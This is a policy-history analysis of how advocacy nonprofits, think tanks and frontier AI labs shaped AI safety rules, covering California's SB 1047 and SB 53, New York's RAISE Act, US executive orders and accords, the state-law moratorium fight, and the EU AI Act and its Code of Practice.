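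Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who signed its letter against SB 1047, gave a different explanation. Musk was suing to stop OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting him. Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know why Encode had joined the case and whether Musk was funding it, and he called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Encode denied that Musk had funded it.

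Encode's brief gave OpenAI a plausible reason to ask about Encode's funding and contacts with Musk, but it is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's request for messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill. OpenAI also subpoenaed other nonprofits that had criticized it, including The Midas Project, which supported SB 53 and said it had no connection with Musk.

The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53, and Encode remained a sponsor until the bill passed. But a company with a large legal budget can impose legal costs on a small nonprofit whether or not its case has merit, and other groups may have taken the episode as a warning. The legislative record wouldn't show whether any of them decided not to work on a bill for that reason.

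### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, Alex Bores's bill on frontier AI, in June 2025. It resembled SB 53 but had stronger penalties, according to the California committee's comparison. The bill gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of the transparency rules and $30 million for later ones, and protected whistleblowers who were contractors as well as employees. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* reports that the bill also required developers to make sure their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in losses.

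Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The agreement cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, a tenth of the original amounts, and brought much of the wording closer to SB 53. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's, and also went further than California on oversight by creating an office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

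Hochul made the cuts, but industry had asked for a weaker bill. Trade groups whose members included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had opposed RAISE, and Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, had criticized it. Anthropic, though a safety-minded lab, was therefore not an ally of the bill's sponsors while the strictest provisions were in dispute.

The timing of advertisements against Bores is poor evidence that they changed Hochul's mind about the bill, though it has attracted suspicion. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reported that a committee tied to the super PAC Leading the Future spent $118,350 in a week on opposing Bores's run for Congress. News that Hochul was considering a weaker bill came shortly afterward. But the advertisements attacked a candidate for another office, and the trade groups had been lobbying for months. The far larger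 sums available to Leading the Future may also have made Hochul worry about her own re-election, but neither the advertisements nor the text of the law can confirm that.

### Audits return in 2026

Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, requires an independent audit, a duty that California had removed from SB 53. Audits address the main weakness of disclosure laws, which is that a company assessing itself decides which tests to run and how to describe the results. An independent auditor can compare the published safety plan with what the company's staff did. The value of an audit depends heavily on who pays the auditor, what the auditor may see and whether the state can act on a bad report. SB 1047, for example, would have required developers to undergo audits but not to follow the auditors' recommendations.

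In 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, one of two California bills on who may check an AI company's work. Fathom, a nonprofit, had developed the proposal and supported the bill. As introduced, it would have had the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. In an August 2024 letter to Newsom, the frontier lab Anthropic had already named a system of private regulators as one way to make safety plans effective.

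Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that had added audits to SB 1047, introduced AB 1405 in 2025. As introduced, the bill would have required AI auditors to register with the state and meet independence standards, but it would not have required anyone to hire an auditor.

SB 813 offered legal protection in return for certification, and AB 1405 put most of its burden on auditors, so a lab gives up less by backing such bills than by accepting a compulsory audit. A lab's endorsement could help either bill pass, but it would be little evidence of whether the lab would accept a compulsory audit. Neither idea came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Fathom and a legislator had put both before the legislature by 2025, so the labs' backing in 2026 could affect the bills' passage and wording but could not have put them on the agenda.

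### Agenda-setting and final wording

Outside organizations did better at getting frontier safety onto state agendas than at controlling what the laws contained. Nonprofits sponsored both of Wiener's bills, and no frontier lab sponsored either. When Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, he wrote that it had "magnified the conversation" about AI threats. He then convened the experts whose report became the basis for the second, SB 53. But Anthropic won specific changes to SB 1047, trade groups won cuts to SB 53, and Hochul reduced the fines in New York.

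The nonprofits' influence on the agenda is hard to separate from the legislators' own aims. Wiener published the main elements of SB 1047 in 2023, before the sponsor lists show any outside help. Either he would have introduced a bill without the nonprofits, or they had already persuaded him in private. The bill's drafts can't show which is true, though his emails and his staff's recollections could. The sponsors probably mattered most in keeping the effort going after the veto, because two of the three returned the next year with a different bill, SB 53, and a much larger coalition. The new bill's listed supporters include unions, parents' groups and the Future of Life Institute.

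Public pressure explains less of the outcome. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though Wiener's office cited polls showing strong support for it, and he signed the narrower bill a year later. Public concern may have made it harder for him to do nothing, which would explain why he convened the working group, but it was not enough to get the audits or the larger penalties into law.

Another explanation is that labs accepted only what they were already doing. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, so the central duty in SB 53 required little new from them. The provisions that would have changed their behavior most, such as audits and the ban on dangerous releases, were dropped. This explanation fits the table well, and it means that counting the surviving provisions would overstate how much the nonprofits influenced the labs.

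OpenAI already had a safety framework and still opposed SB 53, which suggests that a legal duty is more of a burden than a voluntary promise. Anthropic pointed out in 2024 that nothing stopped companies from making misleading statements about their safety protocols. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements and requires developers to report certain incidents to the state.

These records also allow a partial test of Sneha Revanur's claim that SB 1047 had to fail for SB 53 to succeed. SB 53 did grow out of SB 1047, through the veto and the working group. But SB 1047 had passed both houses, and if Newsom had signed it, California would have had a stricter law a year earlier. Newsom alone stopped the bill, after Anthropic had told him in a letter that it was probably worth having.

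## Case histories of federal orders, bills and voluntary accords

Federal AI policy leaves less of a public record than California's bills do. The White House doesn't usually publish drafts of an executive order or name the people who helped write it. Because an order doesn't need a vote in Congress, persuading a few officials can have a large effect, but the next president can quickly revoke the order.

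### RAND and the 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on AI on October 30, 2023. Its strictest clauses relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. The order required developers of the most capable models to report their training plans, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and how they protected their models from theft. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the rules for developers applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

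RAND helped with the order, though accounts differ on how much. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) interviewed his Politico colleague Brendan Bordelon, who had reported that RAND staff shaped parts of the order. Bordelon noted that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and RAND researcher Jeff Alstott had both come from the Biden White House. He had also obtained a recording of a meeting at which other RAND employees voiced concern about the organization's AI work.

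Citing Politico, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican opponent of the order, wrote to Matheny that Alstott and others had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section containing the reporting rules (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025, RAND said in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but that RAND researchers had provided expertise when policymakers asked for it.

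These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Matheny's staff could have done the drafting without him, and a researcher who sends proposed wording to an official is providing expertise on request. The remaining disagreement is over how much of RAND's wording the White House used.

Cruz also claimed that the order adopted all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier. Comparing the order with *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) supports a weaker claim.

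| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Required reports; told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers | Partial |
| Require security against theft for frontier models, perhaps those above 10^26 operations | Required developers above that threshold to report their security measures | Partial |
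| Require independent safety assessments, with unsafe models held back | Required developers to report their own test results | Partial |
| Create a safe harbor where companies can share safety problems | Created no safe harbor in its safety section | None |
| Require sellers of gene synthesis to check their customers | Ordered a framework to encourage screening, including of customers | Partial |
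| Require screening of synthetic genetic material for pathogens | Encouraged screening, and made it a condition of federal research funding to buy from suppliers that follow the framework | Partial |

If a partial match counts as half, the score is

(5 × ½ + 1 × 0) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.42

The order covered most of Alstott's subjects but replaced his proposed requirements with reports, guidelines and funding conditions. It left out his most demanding idea, which was to let the government hold back an unsafe model.

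The shared threshold of 10^26 operations is the clearest textual link between RAND and the order, but it doesn't prove that the number came from Alstott. If RAND was already helping the White House in September, he may have been repeating a figure from a draft he knew. California also used the number in SB 1047 and SB 53, so it remained in use after the order ended.

The labs also had access. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) describes the order as building on voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies. RAND had ties to some of these companies. According to Cruz, Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, and Tasha McCauley, a RAND adjunct, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. In the month Biden signed the order, Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $10.5 million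 to spend at Matheny's discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists a training program, RAND's graduate school and a China research center among the uses.

Cruz inferred from these ties that RAND was serving companies that stood to benefit from the order. But a lab protecting its commercial interests would probably not have asked for Alstott's power to hold back its models. RAND is still an imperfect example of an outsider, both because of these ties and because its staff had worked in government. A student network such as Encode in its early years had no former White House officials to offer the administration.

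The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, hired Ben Buchanan from the center while serving in the White House. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan helped lead the design of limits on exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. He said that he followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner noted that donors often support people who already agree with them, so the funding doesn't show who persuaded whom.

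Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Fortune (2025) reported that his administration argued the order had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on AI companies. Two RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order and advised Congress to consider something more permanent.

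### Why Congress cooled on strict rules

By then, many in Congress had lost interest in strict rules. Licensing had seemed possible in 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for it and Alstott circulated a proposal. In 2024 Politico described a loose campaign against such rules, led by IBM and Meta and joined by Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, the billionaire Charles Koch and several startups. They argued that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would let China take America's lead.

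Two members of the House show how the mood changed. In 2023, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said he was "freaked out" by frontier models and called for regulation. A year later, as co-chair of the House's AI task force, he wanted to know exactly what threat a law was supposed to stop. The task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, called licensing "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, and thought more of his colleagues had come to doubt the dangers.

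The lobbying against licensing may only partly explain why Lieu stopped supporting it. He was asking for evidence, and in 2024 advocates of licensing could offer mostly forecasts. Better evidence might have kept him on their side.

The campaigners' money and business standing seem to have contributed more to the campaign's success than any knowledge gained from training large models. Meta built frontier models, but IBM, Andreessen Horowitz and Koch did not, and they were arguing against a policy that the head of the best-known frontier lab had requested.

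### The moratorium on state AI laws

In 2025 the industry tried to freeze state AI laws through a clause in a budget bill. Keeping the clause was the top priority of several large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Mondaq's *Senate overwhelmingly rejects AI regulation moratorium* adds Google and OpenAI to the companies that pushed for it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the freeze as too blunt.

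A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but under the Byrd Rule each of its provisions has to concern the budget. Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, therefore tied the moratorium to federal grants for AI and broadband. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired. Opponents gave senators with no interest in AI a reason to worry by warning that states regulating AI could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband program, not just of the $500 million in new money that Cruz had attached.

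Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the most vocal Republican opponent, then agreed to a compromise with Cruz. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*, the deal would have cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws. Advocacy groups argued that Tennessee would still lose its protections for children and artists through a loophole. Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99–1 on July 1.

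The final margin is a poor measure of how close the fight had been. Brown and O'Brien report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that, according to the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, the moratorium had looked only hours earlier as if it might survive. If every Democrat opposed the moratorium, its critics needed only four Republicans to remove it. Once they had those votes, other senators had nothing to gain by defending an unpopular measure that was going to lose. The only senator who voted against the amendment was opposing all amendments on principle.

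#### Who stopped it

The decisive question is therefore who persuaded the first few Republicans to oppose the clause. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, Blackburn, Rand Paul and Josh Hawley had reportedly already signed a letter asking the majority leader to drop it, and two more Republican senators had expressed concerns. The hard-right House Freedom Caucus and the advocacy arm of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also opposed it.

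Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists gave the credit to two populists, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and the lawyer Mike Davis. Davis told The Verge that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts with their own senators. The two men also lobbied Blackburn privately. Many of the staffers were on the losing side, which makes their account more credible, but they may have noticed the pressure on Republicans more than the pressure on anyone else.

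State officials had their own powers to protect, and would probably have fought the moratorium on state AI regulations even without AI safety groups. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) quotes Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, celebrating the Senate vote by saying "This is how you take on big tech!"

AI safety groups helped to organize opposition, but probably contributed little to changing Republicans' minds. It is hard to tell even who organized the letter-writing. Obsolete reports that Demand Progress, a technology policy nonprofit, brought together more than 140 groups, and these may be largely the same groups that Americans for Responsible Innovation says it helped to organize. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a commentary by a writer concerned about catastrophic AI risk, concludes that the opposition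 that killed the clause had essentially nothing to do with his main worries. This is unusually good evidence because the writer had every reason to claim a victory for his own side.

The moratorium's defeat in the Senate is strong evidence against the idea that an organization must build frontier models to influence policy. Large AI companies had the support of White House advisers and the Senate committee's chairman, but they lost to people who could turn voters against senators. The opponents also had the easier task of defending existing law. Trump never took a specific public position on the moratorium, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025), so senators could vote it down without defying him.

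#### The order of December 2025

After the defeat, a House subcommittee held another hearing on preemption in September 2025. *AI Hearings* (Akin Gump, 2025) records that the Republican witnesses who favored it came from two think tanks, the R Street Institute and the Stimson Center, and from the University of Texas. None represented a frontier lab. Evidently, people outside the labs can be invited to testify when they agree with the committee's majority, and they can also advocate the policy that industry prefers.

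In December Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that sought to curb state AI laws after the Senate had refused to do so. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of their federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends on the courts, Congress, and how much states need the money.

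The order also called for a proposed federal law that would preempt state AI rules except those on child safety. It did not exempt laws on catastrophic risk, such as California's SB 53. The best-connected part of the coalition against the moratorium thus won a concession. The AI safety groups, which had shared in the coalition's victory in Congress, did not win one and had gained little standing of their own at the White House.

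### The federal bills of 2026

In mid-2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, presented a nearly 300-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Leicht describes its frontier provisions as a federal version of the most ambitious state laws, with better enforcement. The draft would also have strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal agency that tests advanced models. In return, companies would have gained federal preemption of many state laws on AI development.

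The draft shows how ideas from outside organizations can reach Congress indirectly. Nonprofits had sponsored the California bills, and a Republican who had dismissed licensing in 2024 was now proposing national rules modeled on similar state laws. Frontier labs could also supply ideas, and Anthropic had its own draft federal bill.

Prominent safety groups nevertheless rejected the Trahan–Obernolte draft because of preemption. The advertisements that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran against Trahan did not mention the draft's safety measures. They linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one closed with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

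Leicht thinks the groups had two reasons for this. They expected public concern about AI to grow and lead to a better deal later. They had also relied on an alliance with child-safety groups, labor unions and populists to defeat the moratorium, which made it harder to accept a deal because most of those allies would never trade state laws for narrow rules on frontier models.

He worries that politicians who try to write their own safety proposals will expect the same treatment. He also thinks the draft was never going to pass, so the campaign can't be said to have killed it. Its opponents can claim at most that they made sponsoring such a deal politically riskier.

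Trahan's later work moved toward their position. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, another of her bills with Obernolte, to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, which would then set a minimum. For example, if the act required companies to report serious incidents within ten days, it would replace California's usual 15-day deadline but leave New York's 72-hour deadline in place.

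The new version would also widen the duty to report incidents. It would require disclosures and audits when a lab uses AI to develop more advanced AI with little human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. Its provisions on preemption and audits are much closer to what outside organizations had asked for in the states.

The midterms are a simpler explanation, though the advertisements may have contributed. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so Trahan needed Obernolte less. He had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, which also made a stricter bill more attractive.

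The election removed fewer obstacles than one might expect from the seat counts. Any bill that hasn't passed when the old Congress ends in January 2027 has to start again. With 56 senators, Democrats need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and they also need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. A version that Obernolte won't support is therefore easier to pass in the House but harder to enact.

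Outside organizations have several opportunities to influence the new Congress. More than two dozen House members have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which is led by two Democrats and a Republican and plans to help write bills. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for compulsory incident reports, liability rules and government power to halt the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. But some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction. That dispute could delay a bill even if the labs do nothing to slow it.

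### The order of June 2026

The executive branch moved faster than Congress in 2026, and the largest companies had much better access to it. In an interview in KIOS's *Trump signs order requesting AI companies submit products for government review* (2026), Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser to Biden, traced the administration's new interest in testing to Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos in April. The model's ability to find software vulnerabilities worried officials responsible for critical infrastructure. Researchers had warned of such risks for years, but a working model seems to have moved the White House more, which supports the argument that frontier developers can influence policy by producing evidence.

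Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in May but put it off, saying he feared for America's lead. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sacks, who had by then left his White House AI post, played key roles in lobbying him not to sign. An official quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) was less sure of the cause, saying it could be "CEOs, or egos in general". Some in the industry also questioned why the Treasury should lead the work on security vulnerabilities.

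In the order he signed on June 2, Trump asked companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. According to Nelson, the review period was 90 days in the version Trump had shelved in May. Zuckerberg and Sacks failed to stop the order, but the review period shrank after they and others objected. Given the timing, they likely influenced the change, though Trump had his own reasons to want a short review.

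The order also gave industry a continuing role. Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that companies would help design the voluntary framework, while the tests that decide which models it covers would be classified. The director of the National Security Agency would make the final decision on each model. Companies would presumably learn their own scores, but academic researchers and nonprofits couldn't find out what the threshold was or whether officials applied it consistently.

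Outside organizations thus lost their invitation and, more basically, could no longer tell what there was to criticize. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points to a deeper source of dependence on the labs, which employ most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems. A government that needs this expertise has to hire researchers away from the labs, borrow them or rely on nonprofits such as METR.

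Critics disagreed over how voluntary the arrangement was. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called it the functional equivalent of a licensing regime, created without clear authority from Congress. If so, Trump had secretly adopted a form of the policy that safety advocates had publicly sought without success in 2023. But facing possible pressure for refusing a review is still different from needing a license, and a later president could drop the reviews without repealing a law.

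### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it was voluntary and unenforceable in court.

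Five of the six signatories build frontier models, and Nvidia makes the chips. No outside organization signed, nor did Congress, the states or the evaluators who might do the auditing. This episode fits the claim that building frontier models earns a seat at the table better than any other federal episode does.

Two weeks earlier, leading figures in the administration had attacked effective altruism, a movement with links to many AI safety groups (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Critics quoted by Fortune saw the attacks as a distraction from growing public concern about AI (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Anthropic has ties to the same movement and had clashed with the administration over policy, yet its chief executive signed alongside the others. A nonprofit with those ties and no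 frontier model would have had little chance of being invited.

That much access still produced no binding rule. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had recently said that advanced models needed regulation and independent tests before release, so, at least formally, they left the White House with less than they had asked for.

The most obvious reason Trump settled for promises is his own position. He had dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that treating American technological leadership as a matter of national security lets the administration present any slowdown as dangerous. The law didn't force his choice. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers, and Trump could have tried the same.

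The signatories also disagreed among themselves. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had told Trump, in a call he took on stage at a conference, that there was too much alarm about AI and that companies could pace themselves. An agreement that both Huang and Amodei had to sign was unlikely to include much that either opposed.

It is also unclear how hard the labs pressed for binding rules. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report that the Los Angeles Times ran shortly before the signing, Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, said the companies weren't asking for more oversight from that agency. They planned to set the terms of their own audits and choose the evaluators. Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluation lab that could gain business depending on how audits are set up. His observation still fits the accord, which asks companies to have an auditor but doesn't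 give the government power to act on what the auditor finds.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns and now leads an advocacy organization, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk of caution would "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act. The record of voluntary commitments is more mixed. Biden collected promises from 15 companies in 2023 before issuing an order that made some reporting compulsory, but he wanted to regulate, and RAND's staff were available to help him do it.

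The accord could still give evaluators such as METR and Transluce access to AI companies. Six companies have promised to use an external auditor, and Amodei had suggested METR as a possible check on Anthropic's safety practices. Stosz questioned whether evaluators working inside a lab could investigate thoroughly without compromising their independence. If the companies choose the auditors and decide what they may see, an evaluator that reports too much could lose its access, and no federal rule would require the company to restore it.

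## Case history of the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's rules for frontier models are legally binding, unlike the White House accord. The AI Act sets duties for companies that build general-purpose AI models, which, like those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the act in 2021 without these duties. The Council, which represents member governments, and the European Parliament added them over the next two and a half years, while the largest technology companies lobbied to keep them light.

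### What organizations wanted in 2020

Tallberg and colleagues analyzed 505 of the 1,216 responses to a Commission consultation. The rest came from private citizens, from outside the EU or from anonymous senders. Businesses and their associations sent 201 of the 505, NGOs 109 and academic institutions 85.

Respondents rated six possible legal requirements, including human oversight, record-keeping and clear liability rules, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). In the study's regression, the average rating was 4.18 for businesses, 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for NGOs. Businesses and NGOs differed more on questions about the dangers of AI, with averages of 3.92 and 4.60. Technology companies' average rating for the legal requirements was 4.06, compared with 4.22 for other businesses, a difference that could be due to chance.

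Even the businesses' ratings were high, but a high rating on a questionnaire does not commit a company to anything. The consultation also closed more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and none of the six questions covered whether the developer of a general model or the business that uses it should carry out the duties. That became the main dispute, so the study is weak evidence of what frontier labs wanted from the final act.

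### How duties for developers entered the act

The Commission's proposal tied its strictest rules to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, so they largely did not cover models with no fixed use. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* presents a brief in which 57 signatories argued that the draft effectively exempted the developers of such models from several requirements. Later drafts treated these models very differently.

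| Date | Text | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Commission proposal | None specific to them |
| December 2022 | Council position | Some high-risk rules, with the hard questions left to the Commission |
| March 2023 | Proposal by Parliament's two lead negotiators | High-risk rules for systems that write complex text without human oversight |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | Separate, lighter duties for "foundation models" |
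| October 2023 | Option in the final negotiations | Extra duties for the most capable models, including independent audits |
| December 2023 | Compromise | Documentation and copyright duties, plus risk management for the most capable models |

The Future of Life Institute raised the issue early, and its *Strengthening the European Union AI Act* lists a position paper from August 2021. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published in March, addressed general-purpose systems first, and its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), published in May, was entirely about them. In October, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022), the institute published a letter in which ten civil society groups asked for developers to share responsibility with the businesses that use their models.

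When two Parliament committees passed a draft covering general-purpose systems, Jones (2023), in *Progress on the EU AI Act!*, the institute's newsletter, called this "in line with our 2021 position paper". Jones claimed agreement more than causation. NEWS.am, relaying a Politico article, went further and reported that the institute had influenced some of the act's most controversial elements and that most people agreed it had been effective in Brussels. This is attributed influence, but the report includes the views of people who worried that the institute was distracting lawmakers from more pressing harms and who had no reason to flatter it.

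#### ChatGPT as a rival explanation

General-purpose models were on the EU's agenda before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. By then the institute had been writing about them for more than a year, and Parliament had been debating them since at least the summer of 2022, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The Council adopted its position less than a week after ChatGPT's release, too soon for ChatGPT to have prompted it.

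It doesn't follow that the institute put the subject there. Companies also had reason to discuss it, because they wanted the duties to fall on the businesses using their models. A commenter in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that an early Council article on the subject weakened the act by letting companies avoid assessments, but also saw that it gave lawmakers a place to add stricter duties later.

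ChatGPT explains much of what happened next. Parliament's negotiators made their high-risk proposal in March 2023, and members reported 67 meetings about AI that month, the most of any month that year up to October. Lawmakers would almost certainly have taken up general-purpose models in 2023 even without the institute. Its most likely contribution was to timing, since by the time ChatGPT arrived, officials had already spent months arguing over definitions and who should be responsible.

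### What the companies asked for

OpenAI began lobbying on the act before ChatGPT made the company famous. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, described its requests using documents obtained from the Commission. OpenAI staff first met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent officials a seven-page paper. In it, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk by default. The company also wanted to remove an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if their output could pass for human work, and to exempt some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions.

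Parliament's June 2023 position met the first two requests, and a campaigner at the digital rights group Access Now thought a new exemption largely met the third. By preference attainment, OpenAI did very well. But Google and Microsoft had made much the same request about high-risk status, and the center-right member Axel Voss had complained that the March proposal would cover many harmless activities. Parliament's negotiators had also made that proposal six months after OpenAI sent its paper, so the paper can't have persuaded them by then. OpenAI probably contributed to the result, but it couldn't have achieved it alone.

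The companies had far more access than their critics. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI reported by members of Parliament in roughly the first nine months of 2023. Industry accounted for 185 of them (67%) and civil society for about one in ten. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Meta sent governments a 134-page table showing its preferred wording beside each institution's draft, a document few nonprofits could afford to produce.

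This access didn't keep model developers out of the act. Parliament's June text required them to assess foreseeable risks and, if their models were generative, to disclose copyrighted training data. Sam Altman had said in May that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply. He withdrew the threat within days, and Parliament kept the requirements.

#### France, Germany and their start-ups

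The strongest challenge came from governments in late 2023, during the closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting, which put the whole act at risk.

France hoped that Mistral AI, a start-up founded that May, would become a European rival to OpenAI. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, wrote that Parliament's rules would effectively prohibit European language models. He also helped start an open letter against the rules, and 150 companies signed it. The German company Aleph Alpha had recently raised $500 million, and Germany's economy minister said Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe.

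Mistral had only 18 employees. Its influence seems to have come from what two large governments hoped it would become, which makes it an unusually clear case of structural power. This is good evidence that building models, or even credibly promising to, can give a company far more influence than its size would suggest, which supports the seat-at-the-table claim. But Mistral and its allies wanted fewer safety duties, and a safety-minded start-up asking the French government for stricter ones could hardly have appealed to the same hopes.

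#### The December compromise

The attempt to exempt foundation models failed. Under the final act, developers must generally document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

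ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists the exemption's defeat among its achievements. According to its year-end newsletter, the Future of Life Institute also campaigned against the exemption and published a table of the competing proposals. The publicity may have made it harder for governments to insist on the exemption. But Parliament had a formal position to defend and had already shown it would walk out over the issue, so it might well have held firm without either campaign.

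Neither group got everything it wanted. Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* had called voluntary codes "weak substitutes for mandatory regulation", yet the compromise left most of the detail to a voluntary code. It also omitted the compulsory independent audits that had been under discussion in October. Microsoft had asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts, and the US government had suggested that experts should only have to be "sufficiently" independent.

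### Drafting the Code of Practice

The code is voluntary, but following it gives a company a simple way to show that it complies with the act. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) point out in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a company that doesn't follow the code must show that its own methods work as well, which takes much more effort.

The Commission's AI Office gave the drafting to thirteen independent experts, who led four working groups from September 2024. Yoshua Bengio, who was also chairing the International AI Safety Report, led the group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. Research institutes also contributed. According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, its director advised the AI Office on the code. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) lists the code in its *Annual Report 2024* among the projects that drew on its researchers' work. Unlike a California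 bill's sponsor, who can suggest wording to a legislator, the thirteen experts wrote the drafts themselves, though the Commission and a board of member states had to approve the result.

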